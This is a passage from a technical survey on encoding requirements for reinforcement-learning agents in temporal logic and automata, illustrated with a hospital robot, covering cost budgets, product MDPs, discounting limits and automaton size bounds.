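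Skalse and Abate study modal rewards, which can depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. For example, a modal reward could penalise every state from which the agent cannot get back to the start. They prove that in any one known environment, an ordinary reward can produce the same ranking of policies as a modal reward. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward does not really depend on the transition probabilities.

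The designer of the hospital robot can use the positive half of this result. With a map of the building, a program can find every place from which the robot can't reach the charger and label it "trapped". The rule then becomes G ¬trapped, or a cost of 1 for each step in a trapped state. Skalse and Abate object that labelling states this way is laborious and defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unknown environments. This objection is weak for a building with a reliable map, because finding these places is a routine search problem. It is stronger if the robot has to go through doors to learn which ones lock.

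*Computation tree logic* (CTL) can state the rule directly. CTL adds two operators that refer to the possible futures from a state: A means "on every path" and E means "on some path". The rule is

AG EF charger,

which requires that, from every state the robot can reach, some path leads to the charger. For this purpose, the paths after E have to include everything the robot could do and not just what its policy would choose. Otherwise a robot whose policy is to stay in an unlocked storeroom would break the rule. Skalse and Abate note that CTL can express many modal statements, whereas LTL refers only to what in fact occurs.

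A weakness of the formula EF charger is that it is true whenever a path to the charger exists, however improbable that path is. If the storeroom door jams and opens on only one attempt in a million, the formula is still true inside the storeroom. A hospital would probably want a route that works with high probability, or one that the robot can complete before its battery runs out.

Skalse and Abate argue that modal requirements can make an agent more robust. If a simulator underestimates how often a robot slips, a robot trained only to stay out of a stairwell may drive along its edge. Training it instead to avoid places from which it could quickly end up in the stairwell gives some protection against this error.

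### Treating patients equally

Other requirements compare one run with another. Suppose one patient calls the robot in each shift, and the patient belongs to group A or group B with equal probability. The robot comes either promptly or late, and the hospital wants it to treat the two groups alike. A robot that is always prompt meets this requirement, and so does one that is always late. A robot that is prompt only for group A violates it, but no single shift is enough to show this, because each shift has only one patient.

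Each run serves a patient from one of two groups, either promptly or late, and the two equal policies between them produce all four kinds of run. Any LTL formula that both equal policies are certain to satisfy is therefore true on every possible run, so the two unequal policies satisfy it too. Lowering the required satisfaction probability still does not exclude both unequal policies. Each policy's satisfaction probability is the average for its two groups, so the probabilities for the two equal policies have the same sum as those for the two unequal ones. If both equal policies reach a threshold, at least one unequal policy does as well. By the same argument, no single cost budget can allow both equal policies and exclude both unequal ones.

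Two budgets work better if the cost is 1 when a patient from group A waits and −1 when a patient from group B waits, and the budgets together keep the expected total between −0.1 and 0.1. They accept both equal policies, which have an expected total of 0, and reject the unequal ones, which have 0.5 and −0.5. However, these budgets fit only one mix of patients. If 90 per cent of patients belong to group A, the robot that is late for everyone has an expected total of 0.8, and the budgets reject it even though it treats everyone alike.

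Requirements on sets of runs are called *hyperproperties*, a term Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced in 2008. They are common in computer security, where a typical rule is that an outsider must not be able to infer a secret by comparing a program's runs. A limit on expected cost is also a requirement on a set of runs, because it limits an average over them. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) gives average response time as an example of a requirement that is not a property of single runs.

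Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, point out that both LTL and CTL can refer to only one path at a time. They introduce HyperLTL, which adds "for all runs" (∀) and "for some run" (∃) to LTL, so that a formula can compare the labels of several runs. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, uses it to write *observational determinism*, the rule that a program with the same public input must always show the same output. Equal treatment has the same form if urgency is the input and promptness is the output:

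∀r ∀r′ (urgent in r ↔ urgent in r′) → G(prompt in r ↔ prompt in r′).

For every pair of shifts r and r′, if the two calls are equally urgent, the robot must be prompt in both or in neither. The formula does not include the patient's group, so group cannot justify a difference in promptness.

This formula is probably too strict for a hospital. If a crowded corridor delays the robot in one shift but not in another, the formula is false, even though nobody has been discriminated against. Finkbeiner also describes a more lenient security rule, *generalised noninterference*. Applied to the robot, it would require that for any two shifts there is a possible third, with the patient group of the first and the urgency and promptness of the second. Random delays do not violate this rule. But a robot that is prompt for 99 per cent of group A and 1 per cent of group B also satisfies it, because either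 group might receive prompt or late service. To exclude that robot, a specification has to compare probabilities, and Finkbeiner discusses extensions of HyperLTL that do so.

The lenient rule is also harder to check. For a known finite system, Finkbeiner reports that verifying a formula with only "for all runs" takes comparatively little computation. Each switch between "for all" and "for some" can increase the computation exponentially.

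Agents can also learn from HyperLTL formulas. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains several policies together to maximise the probability that their runs jointly satisfy a formula. In one task, a firefighter and a medic move around a nine-cell grid. The firefighter must put out three fires, and the medic must reach two victims without entering a burning cell. The two must also stay close enough to communicate. The formula requires that for every run of the firefighter there is a suitable run of the medic.

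Hsu and colleagues replace "there is a run" with a function that maps each firefighter run to a medic run, and train the agents on a robustness score. They report that their method handles complex requirements better than the other specification-based methods they tested. But the runs in the wildfire task belong to two agents acting at the same time, whereas equal treatment compares one robot's behaviour on different occasions. None of the tasks they describe tests that kind of comparison.

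## Translating a formula into a cost

A cost budget can enforce R2 only if there is a record of whether the robot has already disinfected itself. A finite automaton can keep that record. Once the agent can observe the record, a safety formula with a probability threshold can be written as an ordinary cost budget.

### An automaton for R2

The automaton for ¬ward W disinfect has three states. It starts in *waiting* and moves according to the labels of each step.

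| Current state | Labels at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | disinfect, with or without ward | Disinfected |
| Waiting | ward without disinfect | Violated |
| Waiting | neither | Waiting |
| Disinfected | anything | Disinfected |
| Violated | anything | Violated |

If the robot disinfects itself at step 1 and enters the ward at step 2, the automaton moves to *disinfected* at step 1 and stays there. If the robot enters the ward first, the automaton moves to *violated* and stays there even if the robot disinfects itself later. The stricter rule, which requires disinfection before every visit, needs a fourth state for when the robot is on the ward. If the robot doesn't disinfect itself at the step when it leaves, the automaton returns to *waiting*.

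Every safety formula has an automaton with a *violated* state like this one, because every violation can be detected after finitely many steps and no later step can undo it. In *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, Xuan and Wang (2026) use the dual construction for guarantee formulas, which they call co-safe. Their automaton stays in an accepting state once the run has satisfied the formula.

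### The product MDP

The *product MDP* pairs each state s of the environment with a state q of the automaton. Its transition probabilities are

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L(s′) is the set of labels in the new state and δ is the automaton's transition table. All the randomness comes from the environment, since the automaton's next state follows from the labels.

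The corridor outside the ward is now several product states, including "corridor, waiting" and "corridor, disinfected". A policy that depends only on the current product state can turn back in the first and go through the door in the second. The same policy needs memory in the original environment.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) show in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can train on the product without knowing any transition probabilities. A program lets the environment take a step, reads the new labels and looks up the next automaton state. The product has a larger state space than the environment alone, though.

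### Charging once

Let the cost be 1 at the step where the automaton first enters *violated* and 0 at every other step, and let C be a run's total undiscounted cost. The automaton never leaves *violated*, so it enters that state at most once, and C is either 0 or 1. It is 1 exactly when the run violates the formula. Therefore

E[C] = 1 × P(C = 1) + 0 × P(C = 0) = P(the run violates the formula).

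The requirement to satisfy R2 with probability at least 0.99 is now the budget E[C] ≤ 0.01 on the product MDP. This also works for infinite runs, since at most one term in the sum is nonzero.

A budget on the number of unsafe steps only gives an upper bound on the probability of violation. With the automaton, only the first violation incurs a cost, so the expected cost equals that probability. In the example from Littman and colleagues, the direct route always crosses a bad state, and the slippery route leads into it with probability p. Their expected costs are now 1 and p, so the slippery route ranks as safer, as the designer wanted.

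The equality no longer holds with discounting, because a violation at step T adds γᵀ to the cost instead of 1. If a run ended with probability 1 − γ after each step, γᵀ would be the probability that it lasted until step T. The discounted budget therefore limits the probability of a violation before a random ending, which at γ = 0.99 comes after 100 steps on average. A robot that always breaks the rule late in its shift can still meet this budget.

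With several formulas, the product includes one automaton for each. The designer can give each automaton its own cost, so that each formula has a separate threshold, or assign a single cost to the first violation of any formula, so that all the formulas share one threshold.

The product removes the need to remember the past, but the best policy may still be random, as in any constrained MDP. An example from Xuan and Wang, adapted to the hospital, shows both points. The robot should visit the pharmacy as often as possible, subject to visiting the disinfection station with probability at least 0.9. It cannot leave the pharmacy once there. In half of all shifts, the robot can keep trying to reach the station before it goes to the pharmacy, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. In the other half, it cannot leave the station either, so it can visit only one of the two.

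In the first kind of shift, the best policy is to keep trying to reach the station until the robot has visited it, then go to the pharmacy. This policy requires a record of the visit, which the product state contains. In the second kind, the robot should choose the station with probability 0.8 and the pharmacy with probability 0.2. Overall, it reaches the station with probability 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the pharmacy with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. No deterministic policy does as well within the limit.

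### A recipe for building the cost

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describe a general way to turn a set of prohibited trajectories into a cost. The designer supplies three functions:

- A *translation function* turns each step of the environment into a symbol from a small alphabet.
- A *recognizer*, such as a finite automaton, reads the symbol and updates its state.
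- A *cost assignment* gives each recognizer state a number.

Applying the three in order gives the cost of each step. The translation function allows a small automaton to monitor a robot with continuous sensors and motors. For simulated walking robots, Quint and colleagues translate a negative force on a joint into "left" and a positive one into "right". Their rule against dithering prohibits the sequences left, right, left, right and right, left, right, left. For a rule about collisions, the translation function sorts the strongest reading from the robot's hazard sensors into one of ten levels.

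This recipe attaches costs to states, so if *violated* has cost 1 in the automaton for R2, the robot incurs that cost again at every later step. To count the violation only once, a designer can split the state in two. The automaton then enters *just violated*, which has cost 1, and moves at the next step to *already violated*, which has cost 0. For other rules, repeated costs are appropriate. If the automaton restarts after each violation, the budget limits the expected number of violations. That suits a rule against dithering, where the tenth violation wears out a joint as much as the first.

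The agent also has to observe the recognizer's state. Otherwise, entering the ward would sometimes have a cost of 1 and sometimes 0, with no difference the agent could observe. Quint and colleagues therefore add the recognizer's state to the agent's input. If the translation function has its own memory, the input has to include that too.

A cost that appears only at the moment of violation gives the agent no warning. Quint and colleagues add a term that depends on how close the recognizer is to a violation:

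G′(q, q′) = G(q′) + β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)).

Here G is the original cost, β sets the strength of the extra term, and Φ rises from near 0 towards 1 as the expected time to a violation shrinks. The extra term adds cost when the agent moves towards a violation and subtracts cost when it moves away. For a fixed Φ, the discounted extra terms of an endless run sum to −βΦ(q₀), where q₀ is the recognizer's initial state. This sum is the same for every run, so it does not change which policy has the lower cost, but a budget on G′ has to shift by the same amount.

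### Why discounted rewards are not enough

When shifts have a fixed length, a designer can leave out the discount and keep the exact equality. Most learning algorithms for endless runs rely on discounting, however, so a discounted reward or cost that still selects the right policies would be useful. Alur and colleagues examine whether one exists. They require a translation to construct the reward without using the transition probabilities, because a learning agent does not know them. Every policy that maximises the reward must also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are.

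The reward may come from a reward machine, an automaton whose state records what has happened so far. The automaton for R2 becomes a reward machine if it outputs a reward of −1 on entering *violated* and 0 otherwise.

Alur and colleagues prove that even with memory, no discounted reward works for all reachability formulas, such as F charger. Suppose the robot can take a ramp or wait for a lift. The ramp leads to the charger in one step with probability 0.9, but otherwise the robot gets stuck forever. The lift comes with a small probability at each step after the first, so a robot that waits is certain to reach the charger eventually. Waiting maximises the probability of satisfying F charger. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the expected discounted rewards are:

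| γ | Probability that the lift comes, per step | Ramp | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Raising γ makes the lift the better choice, but a slower lift reverses the order again.

The general proof starts with an environment where the ramp always works and the lift never comes. Any correct reward must give the ramp a higher total, by some gap ε. Now suppose the ramp fails very rarely and the lift comes very rarely. A discounted total depends almost entirely on the early steps, which have hardly changed, so the ramp still has the higher total, even though the lift now reaches the charger with certainty and the ramp does not. The argument works for any γ below 1. It also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, because it doesn't rely on the machine's memory being finite.

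In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) call the property behind this result uniform continuity. Under a discounted reward machine, two runs that agree for long enough have nearly the same discounted total, whatever happens afterwards. The objective of eventually reaching the charger lacks this property, because two runs can agree for any number of steps and still differ on whether they ever reach it.

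Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof covers safety. Suppose one robot enters the stairwell at the first step with probability 0.1 and never enters after that. Another avoids it at the first step but, until it enters, has a 0.001 probability of doing so at each later step. If only the first entry has a cost, set at 1, and γ = 0.99, their expected discounted costs are 0.1 and about 0.09. The second robot looks safer, even though it is certain to enter the stairwell eventually if it runs forever.

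Modifying the environment helps, but it does not always make a translation *robust*, meaning that any policy close enough to the best reward is also close to the best satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues define a wider class of translations that can change the environment as long as a program can simulate the new one without knowing the transition probabilities. The product MDP is a simple case. They prove that no such translation from safety specifications to discounted rewards is robust if each simulated step uses at most one step of the real environment.

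Over an endless run, a tiny change in transition probabilities can change which policy is safest. Suppose a robot must stay out of a stairwell. It can wait in a lobby without risk or leave through a passage that always ends in the stairwell, so waiting forever is safe. Now suppose each step in the lobby carries a one-in-a-million risk of entering the stairwell, and the passage leads to a permanently safe room with the same probability. A robot that waits forever will eventually enter the stairwell, so the best policy is to leave at once, which succeeds with probability one in a million. That policy always fails in the original environment. Over a shift of 1,000 steps, waiting remains the best policy because it is still safe with probability 0.999.

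### Long-run averages

Using the average per step over an endless run instead of the discounted sum makes the result independent of when the event happens. For safety, the cost is 0 at every step before the violation and 1 at every step after it. If the robot enters the stairwell at step 300, its average cost after n steps is about (n − 300)/n, which approaches 1 as n grows. A violation at step 3 million gives the same limit, and a run without a violation averages 0. The expected long-run average is therefore the probability of violation. For reachability, a reward of 0 before the event and 1 at every step after it works the same way.

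Without memory, a single visit to the stairwell has no effect on a long-run average cost. With the automaton, that visit changes the cost of every later step. A long-run average requires the cost to be applied repeatedly while the agent is in *violated*, whereas an undiscounted total requires it only once.

Both constructions are *abstract* reward machines: they read only labels, so they work in any building. Alur and colleagues prove that no abstract reward machine with long-run averages works in every environment for "infinitely often", the form of R4. For example, the obvious machine gives a reward of 1 for each step at the charger. A robot that returns once every 1,000 steps forever satisfies R4 but averages only 0.001. A robot that stays at the charger forever with probability 0.9, and otherwise breaks down at once, averages 0.9, even though it violates R4 when it breaks down.

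A better machine would give a reward of 1 at every step if the robot had charged within the last 1,000 steps. But a robot that returns every 10,000 steps would then average only 0.1, although it obeys R4 just as well. Any machine with finitely many states has this problem. It must give a higher average reward to runs that are always at the charger than to runs that never are, and visits can be so rare that the average is almost the same as with no visits.

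Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine could succeed if its design used the environment's states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can, for every LTL formula and for the wider class of rules that automata on infinite runs can recognise. Memory is still essential, because without it no long-run average reward can express a rule such as visiting a petrol station exactly once.

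The machine in this proof searches for a set of states, with one chosen action in each, such that a robot taking those actions stays in the set forever and satisfies the formula. For R4, this could be a loop through the charger. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step while the robot follows the chosen actions, so a long loop earns as much as a short one. The machine is not given the possible transitions in advance, so it records those it observes and revises the set. If the robot takes a different action, the reward stops until the robot discovers a new transition.

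This is consistent with the result for abstract machines, because the design can account for every loop that fits in a given finite environment. But storing every possible combination of transitions makes the machine exponentially large. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton for the formula.

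*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* also gives a learning algorithm. In round k, the algorithm solves a problem with discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k, to an accuracy that improves with k. With probability 1, every policy it produces after some round is optimal, but the user has no way to tell when that round has been reached.

### Büchi automata for liveness

R4 has no bad prefix, so no automaton can check it by detecting a violation. A *Büchi automaton* instead accepts a run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough for R4, an accepting state *at the charger* and a non-accepting state *away*.

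Some formulas, such as F G ¬ward, cannot be translated into a deterministic Büchi automaton. This formula requires the robot to eventually stay out of the ward for good. If a deterministic Büchi automaton could recognise it, the automaton would have to visit an accepting state whenever the robot stayed out for long enough. The robot could then enter the ward for one step, stay out until the automaton visited an accepting state again, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept this run even though it violates the formula.

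A *limit-deterministic* Büchi automaton solves the problem by starting in a part without accepting states and allowing a jump at any time to a second part, where the labels determine every move. For F G ¬ward, the automaton remains in an accepting state of the second part as long as the robot stays out of the ward, and any visit after the jump leads to a dead end. Hasanbeig and colleagues explain that the jump becomes an extra action for the agent in the product MDP. Taking it commits the robot to staying out of the ward from then on.

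The type of automaton matters because an agent cannot foresee future events. In an ordinary nondeterministic automaton, the right choice may depend on those events, so the product can understate the best satisfaction probability. Suitable limit-deterministic automata avoid this problem, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses them for this purpose.

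Earlier work used deterministic *Rabin automata*, which have one or more pairs of sets of transitions, with one set in each pair labeled bad and the other good. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run uses bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues defined a separate reward function for each pair that penalizes bad transitions and rewards good ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every optimal policy also does so when the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) showed in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this method can fail to find the best policy.

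A small example shows one way this can happen. The robot starts at random in the east or west wing, and the formula requires it to settle permanently at either the east charger or the west one. Each charger has its own pair. Under the reward for the east pair, a robot in the west wing gets the same penalty at every step whatever it does, so it does no better by settling at the west charger than by wandering forever. The reward for the west pair fails in the same way in the east wing, and changing the penalty or the discount factor does not fix either reward.

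### Rewards that are right only in the limit

Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and added an artificial goal state to the product. Each time the robot passes an accepting point, the run moves to the goal with probability 1 − λ, where λ is slightly below 1. The agent maximises its probability of reaching the goal. If a run passes K accepting points, this probability is

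1 − λᴷ.

The value equals 1 if K is infinite, however far apart the visits are. If K is finite, the value should be 0, so the agent receives some undeserved credit.

Suppose one robot keeps returning to the charger forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks down before its first visit. Another always breaks down after 1,000 visits. At λ = 0.99, the first robot scores 0.9 and the second scores more than 0.9999, so the agent prefers the one that always violates R4. At λ = 0.9999, the second robot's score falls to about 0.095, so the agent correctly prefers the first.

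Hahn and colleagues prove that the score approaches the satisfaction probability as λ approaches 1. In any finite environment, if λ is large enough, the policies that maximize the reward also maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. But Alur and colleagues point out that how large λ must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In practice, users choose a large default with no guarantee that it is large enough.

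Other schemes discount selectively. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, by Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), uses *eventual discounting*, which applies the discount only when the agent visits an accepting state. The agent earns γ for the first visit, γ² for the second and so on, regardless of the time between visits, so K visits earn it γ(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ) in total. Dividing by the largest possible total, γ/(1 − γ), gives 1 − γᴷ. This is the same score as in the method of Hahn and colleagues, with γ in place of λ, so the two methods have the same weakness.

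A third scheme has one discount factor, β, at accepting states and another, γ, everywhere else. Each accepting state gives a reward of 1 − β. A run that starts at an accepting state and returns every n steps has a total of

(1 − β) / (1 − βγⁿ⁻¹).

With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the total is about 0.92 for n = 10 but about 0.10 for n = 1,000, although both runs satisfy the formula. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) proves that the expected total approaches the satisfaction probability if γ approaches 1 sufficiently faster than β does. For example, raising γ to 0.999999 while keeping β at 0.99 increases the total for n = 1,000 to about 0.91.

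### Recent work on long-run averages

Such limits are one reason for renewed interest in algorithms that maximise the long-run average directly. Many of these algorithms require a *communicating* environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other. Even if the hospital meets this condition, the product MDP may not, because an automaton can enter a state it never leaves.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) address this for *absolute liveness* formulas in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. A satisfiable formula φ belongs to this class if it is equivalent to F φ, which means that a satisfying run still satisfies φ after any finite beginning is added. R4 qualifies because a robot that returns to the charger infinitely often from some point on also does so over the whole run. Kazemi and colleagues construct a reward machine that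 keeps the product communicating, which is possible because forgetting a finite part of the past never changes whether a run satisfies the formula.

Their agent learns in one continuous run, without being reset to a starting position. The learning algorithm subtracts a running estimate of the average reward per step from each reward, so an action's value measures how much better or worse it is than usual. In their tests, the algorithm reliably found optimal policies, including in cases where earlier methods failed because the product was not communicating. They also extend the method to agents that have an ordinary reward as well. Such an agent first maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, then uses the reward only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum.

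R1, R2 and R3 are not absolute liveness formulas. For example, F G ¬stairwell is much weaker than R1 because it allows any finite number of visits to the stairwell before the robot stays out for good. A safety formula's product is also not communicating if a violation is possible, because the robot can never return from *violated* to a state where it has kept the rule.

Safety rules therefore require methods for *multichain* MDPs, where a policy can end up in separate groups of states that it never leaves. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) explains that these MDPs are harder to solve because the best long-run average can depend on where the agent starts, and a single optimality equation is not enough. It develops faster versions of value iteration, a standard method for calculating policies. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses a hierarchical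 approach that breaks the learning problem into parts.

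## What the translation costs in states and data

The automaton for R2 has only three states, but some one-line formulas need automata with billions. The product MDP can contain a copy of the environment for every automaton state, so a large automaton gives the agent much more to learn. For most formulas, including some with small automata, no fixed amount of experience guarantees a nearly optimal policy in every environment.

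### How large an automaton can get

In *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018) translate LTL into several kinds of automata, whose worst-case sizes are about as small as possible. For a formula of length n, these sizes are as follows, where O(n) means at most a constant times n.

| Automaton | Worst-case number of states |
|---|---|
| Nondeterministic Büchi | 2^O(n) |
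| Limit-deterministic Büchi | 2^(2^O(n)) |
| Deterministic Rabin | 2^(2^O(n)) |

*From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) gives the same doubly exponential bound for deterministic parity automata, which also read infinite runs. For finite runs, *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) also gives a doubly exponential bound, for the deterministic finite automata that check LTLf formulas. An ordinary nondeterministic automaton is usually unsuitable for a learning agent, so the larger sizes apply.

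The bound comes from the construction by Esparza and colleagues, which labels each state with the formula that the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For R2, the label is the original formula in the *waiting* state, "true" in the *disinfected* state and "false" in the *violated* state.

Reading a step only recombines parts of the original formula with "and" and "or", without creating new temporal operators. A formula with n parts has at most 2^(2ⁿ) different combinations, because that is the number of true-or-false functions of n inputs. R2 has three parts (¬ward, disinfect and the whole formula), so the bound is 256 states, but it needs only three.

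### Where the exponentials come from

R3 requires the robot to reach the charger within 20 steps of a low-battery warning. Its automaton has 22 states: one for "no unanswered warning", 20 for the number of steps left, and one for a violation. A second warning during the countdown needs no extra states, because reaching the charger by the first deadline also meets the second.

Suppose the hospital instead wants the robot at the charger exactly 20 steps after every warning. The formula is G(low → X²⁰ charger), where X²⁰ means 20 nested next operators. Each warning creates a separate obligation, so the automaton has to record which of the last 20 steps had a warning. There are 2²⁰ possible records, just over a million. A nondeterministic automaton needs as many, because the robot has to meet every obligation and guessing does not shorten the list. A formula with n parts can have up to 2ⁿ such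 lists, which causes the single exponential.

Deterministic automata can need exponentially more states than nondeterministic ones. Suppose a robot must be at the charger exactly ten steps before the last step of its shift. A nondeterministic automaton with 12 states can check this by guessing when that step has come and then counting ten more. A deterministic automaton cannot guess, so it must record whether the robot was at the charger at each of the last 11 steps, which takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 states. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* identifies this use of nested next operators, which count the ten steps, as one cause of an unavoidable doubly exponential increase in the size of a related kind of automaton.

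A double exponential arises when the automaton has to record a set of items drawn from exponentially many possibilities. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues construct a family of formulas that requires this in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (2016). In a hospital version, the robot works in rounds. In each round it receives any number of n-bit patient codes, then a closing signal and one final code. The final code must match one received earlier in the round.

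The length of the formula grows only with n². A deterministic automaton has to record the set of codes received so far, and there are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) sets:

| Bits per code | Possible codes | Possible sets of codes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

A nondeterministic automaton can guess which code will end the round and store only that one. A limit-deterministic automaton must eventually stop guessing, but the rounds go on forever, and Sickert and colleagues prove that it still needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) gives a family of formulas that grow only linearly with n and have the same lower bound for deterministic automata.

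Another representation can avoid the double exponential for some purposes. In *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata*, Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork (2026) translate LTL, with only a single exponential, into families of small automata that can have several possible runs on an input but at most one accepting run. For a restricted version of these families, they can efficiently compute the probability that a Markov chain satisfies the formula. A Markov chain has random transitions but no choice of actions, so this could help an engineer check a finished policy in a known environment, but it does not give an agent a product MDP to train on.

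### What translators produce in practice

Worst cases are a poor guide to the formulas people write. Sickert and colleagues ran five translators on 359 formulas, some from earlier publications and some random. Each tool had five minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per formula.

| Translator | Automaton | Total states | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ltl2ldba (their own) | Limit-deterministic | 9,518 | 2 |
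| Rabinizer | Deterministic Rabin | 10,616 | 2 |
| Spot, with a conversion step | Limit-deterministic | 29,559 | 0 |
| ltl3ba, with a conversion step | Limit-deterministic | 55,444 | 3 |
| ltl2dstar | Deterministic Rabin | 382,350 | 1 |

The lowest total works out to about 27 states per formula. A formula that a tool failed to translate presumably adds nothing to that tool's total, so the comparison somewhat understates the relative performance of Spot, which translated them all. The choice of translator matters most for deeply nested formulas. For one of these, ltl2ldba produced 28 states and ltl2dstar produced 109,839. On some simpler formulas, ltl2dstar produced the smaller automaton, for example 7 states against 19.

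These are 2016 versions of the tools, but automaton size still matters. In the 2022 journal version of the parity paper, *From linear temporal logic and limit-deterministic Büchi automata to deterministic parity automata*, Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues warn that parity automata often grow very fast in practice.

Recent translators can avoid building states that no run reaches. Lidell and Piterman (2026), in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*, construct states only as needed, even for formulas with past operators. These operators can make a formula exponentially shorter, and they suit rules like R2, which is naturally a statement about the past. Building states on demand suits a learning agent, whose program can create an automaton state when a run first enters it.

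Some fragments of LTL have smaller worst-case automata. If no "until" appears inside an "always", a limit-deterministic automaton needs only singly exponentially many states, although a deterministic Rabin automaton may still need doubly exponentially many. R1, R2 and R3 belong to this fragment. The stricter version of R2, which requires a disinfection before every visit, does not, because it has a weak until inside an "always". Its automaton still has only four states, so a designer should translate a formula and count the automaton's states before rejecting the formula as too large.

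### Three deadlines at once

Suppose the hospital adds two more rules like R3. After a nurse's call, the robot must reach the nurses' station within 20 steps, and after a spill alert it must reach the supply room within 20 steps. Each of the three rules has 21 automaton states in which it has not been broken, which gives 21³ = 9,261 joint states. Recording which rules the robot has already broken raises the number to 22³ = 10,648.

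If the map has 1,000 positions and the robot has four possible moves, a table with one value for each move in each position has 4,000 entries. Including the joint automaton state increases that to about 37 million. Basic Q-learning updates one entry per step, so a million steps of experience would reach less than 3 per cent of the table. Many of the joint states never occur or hardly matter. But the robot most needs good values in some of the rare ones, where two deadlines are about to expire and meeting them requires moving in opposite directions.

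A neural network does not store a separate value for every state, so its size need not grow in the same way. The designer could give it 66 inputs, one for each state of each automaton, or three numbers, the time left under each rule. With three numbers, what the network learns about having 12 steps left also affects its estimate for 11. That reduces the data needed, but it can cause errors where a single step matters. If the charger is 12 steps away, 12 steps are enough but 11 are not, and a network that has seen few such cases may estimate nearly the same value for both.

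### Using one step of experience many times

The automaton's transition table is known in advance, and the environment's transition probabilities don't depend on the automaton's state. If the robot drives from one corridor cell to the next with 12 steps left on its charging deadline, the same move would have been just as likely with five steps left or with no warning at all. A program can therefore take one real step, look up the next automaton state for each of the 9,261 joint states, and update the learner's table for all of them.

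With this method, the robot must try each move in each position about as often as it would without the rules, rather than repeating every move for each combination of deadlines. This saves data but not computation, since each step now triggers thousands of updates. The method works with Q-learning, which can learn from invented experience that its current policy would not have produced. PPO cannot use that experience directly because it learns from runs of its current policy.

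Shah and colleagues' method, CyclER, reuses experience at the level of whole episodes. In their example, an agent moves around a plane and must repeatedly visit the red, green and yellow regions while avoiding the blue. It also earns an ordinary reward for visiting small purple regions. If the agent is rewarded for satisfying the formula only when the automaton reaches its accepting state, it may never complete the tour by chance, and it learns to collect the purple rewards and ignore the formula.

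CyclER first lists the paths to accepting states and the loops that return to them, leaving out any that contain smaller loops. After each episode, it calculates how far the agent progressed along each and bases the reward on the one with the most progress. The designer does not have to find and remove loops that are impossible on the map, such as one that requires the agent to be in the yellow and green regions at once, because the agent makes more progress on loops it can complete. The list may become a problem for large automata, since the number of loops can grow exponentially with the number of states.

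Running each rule's automaton as a separate monitor also saves memory. Three monitors have 66 states in total, and updating them takes only three table lookups per step. The agent can then learn a separate cost estimate for each rule from the position and that rule's monitor, which requires 22,000 position-and-monitor pairs per rule instead of more than nine million for the joint state.

These estimates are only approximate, though. The robot's chance of reaching the charger in time depends on whether it is about to turn round and answer a nurse, and the charging monitor doesn't record the nurse's call. Separate monitors detect violations exactly, but the best policy may still need to consider all three deadlines.

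### What a budget saves

A cost budget needs no translation. If the cost depends only on the current state and action, each budget adds one cost function and one limit, and the environment keeps its original states.

For a rule like R3, however, a cost budget needs as much memory as the automaton. Any device that detects exactly when the robot breaks R3 must distinguish all 22 situations, because for any two of them, some continuation leads to different results. For example, a robot that stays away from the charger for five more steps breaks the rule if it had five steps left, but can still reach the charger in time if it had six. A designer who adds a timer to the robot's state and assigns a cost when the timer runs out has built the same 22-state automaton by hand.

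A budget makes it easy to settle for a weaker rule that needs fewer states. The designer could assign a cost of 1 to every step that the robot spends away from the charger with a low battery, and limit the average cost to 20 per warning. This needs no timer if the state already includes the battery level. But a robot that takes 10 steps to reach the charger after half its warnings and 30 after the rest meets the limit, although it breaks R3 half the time.

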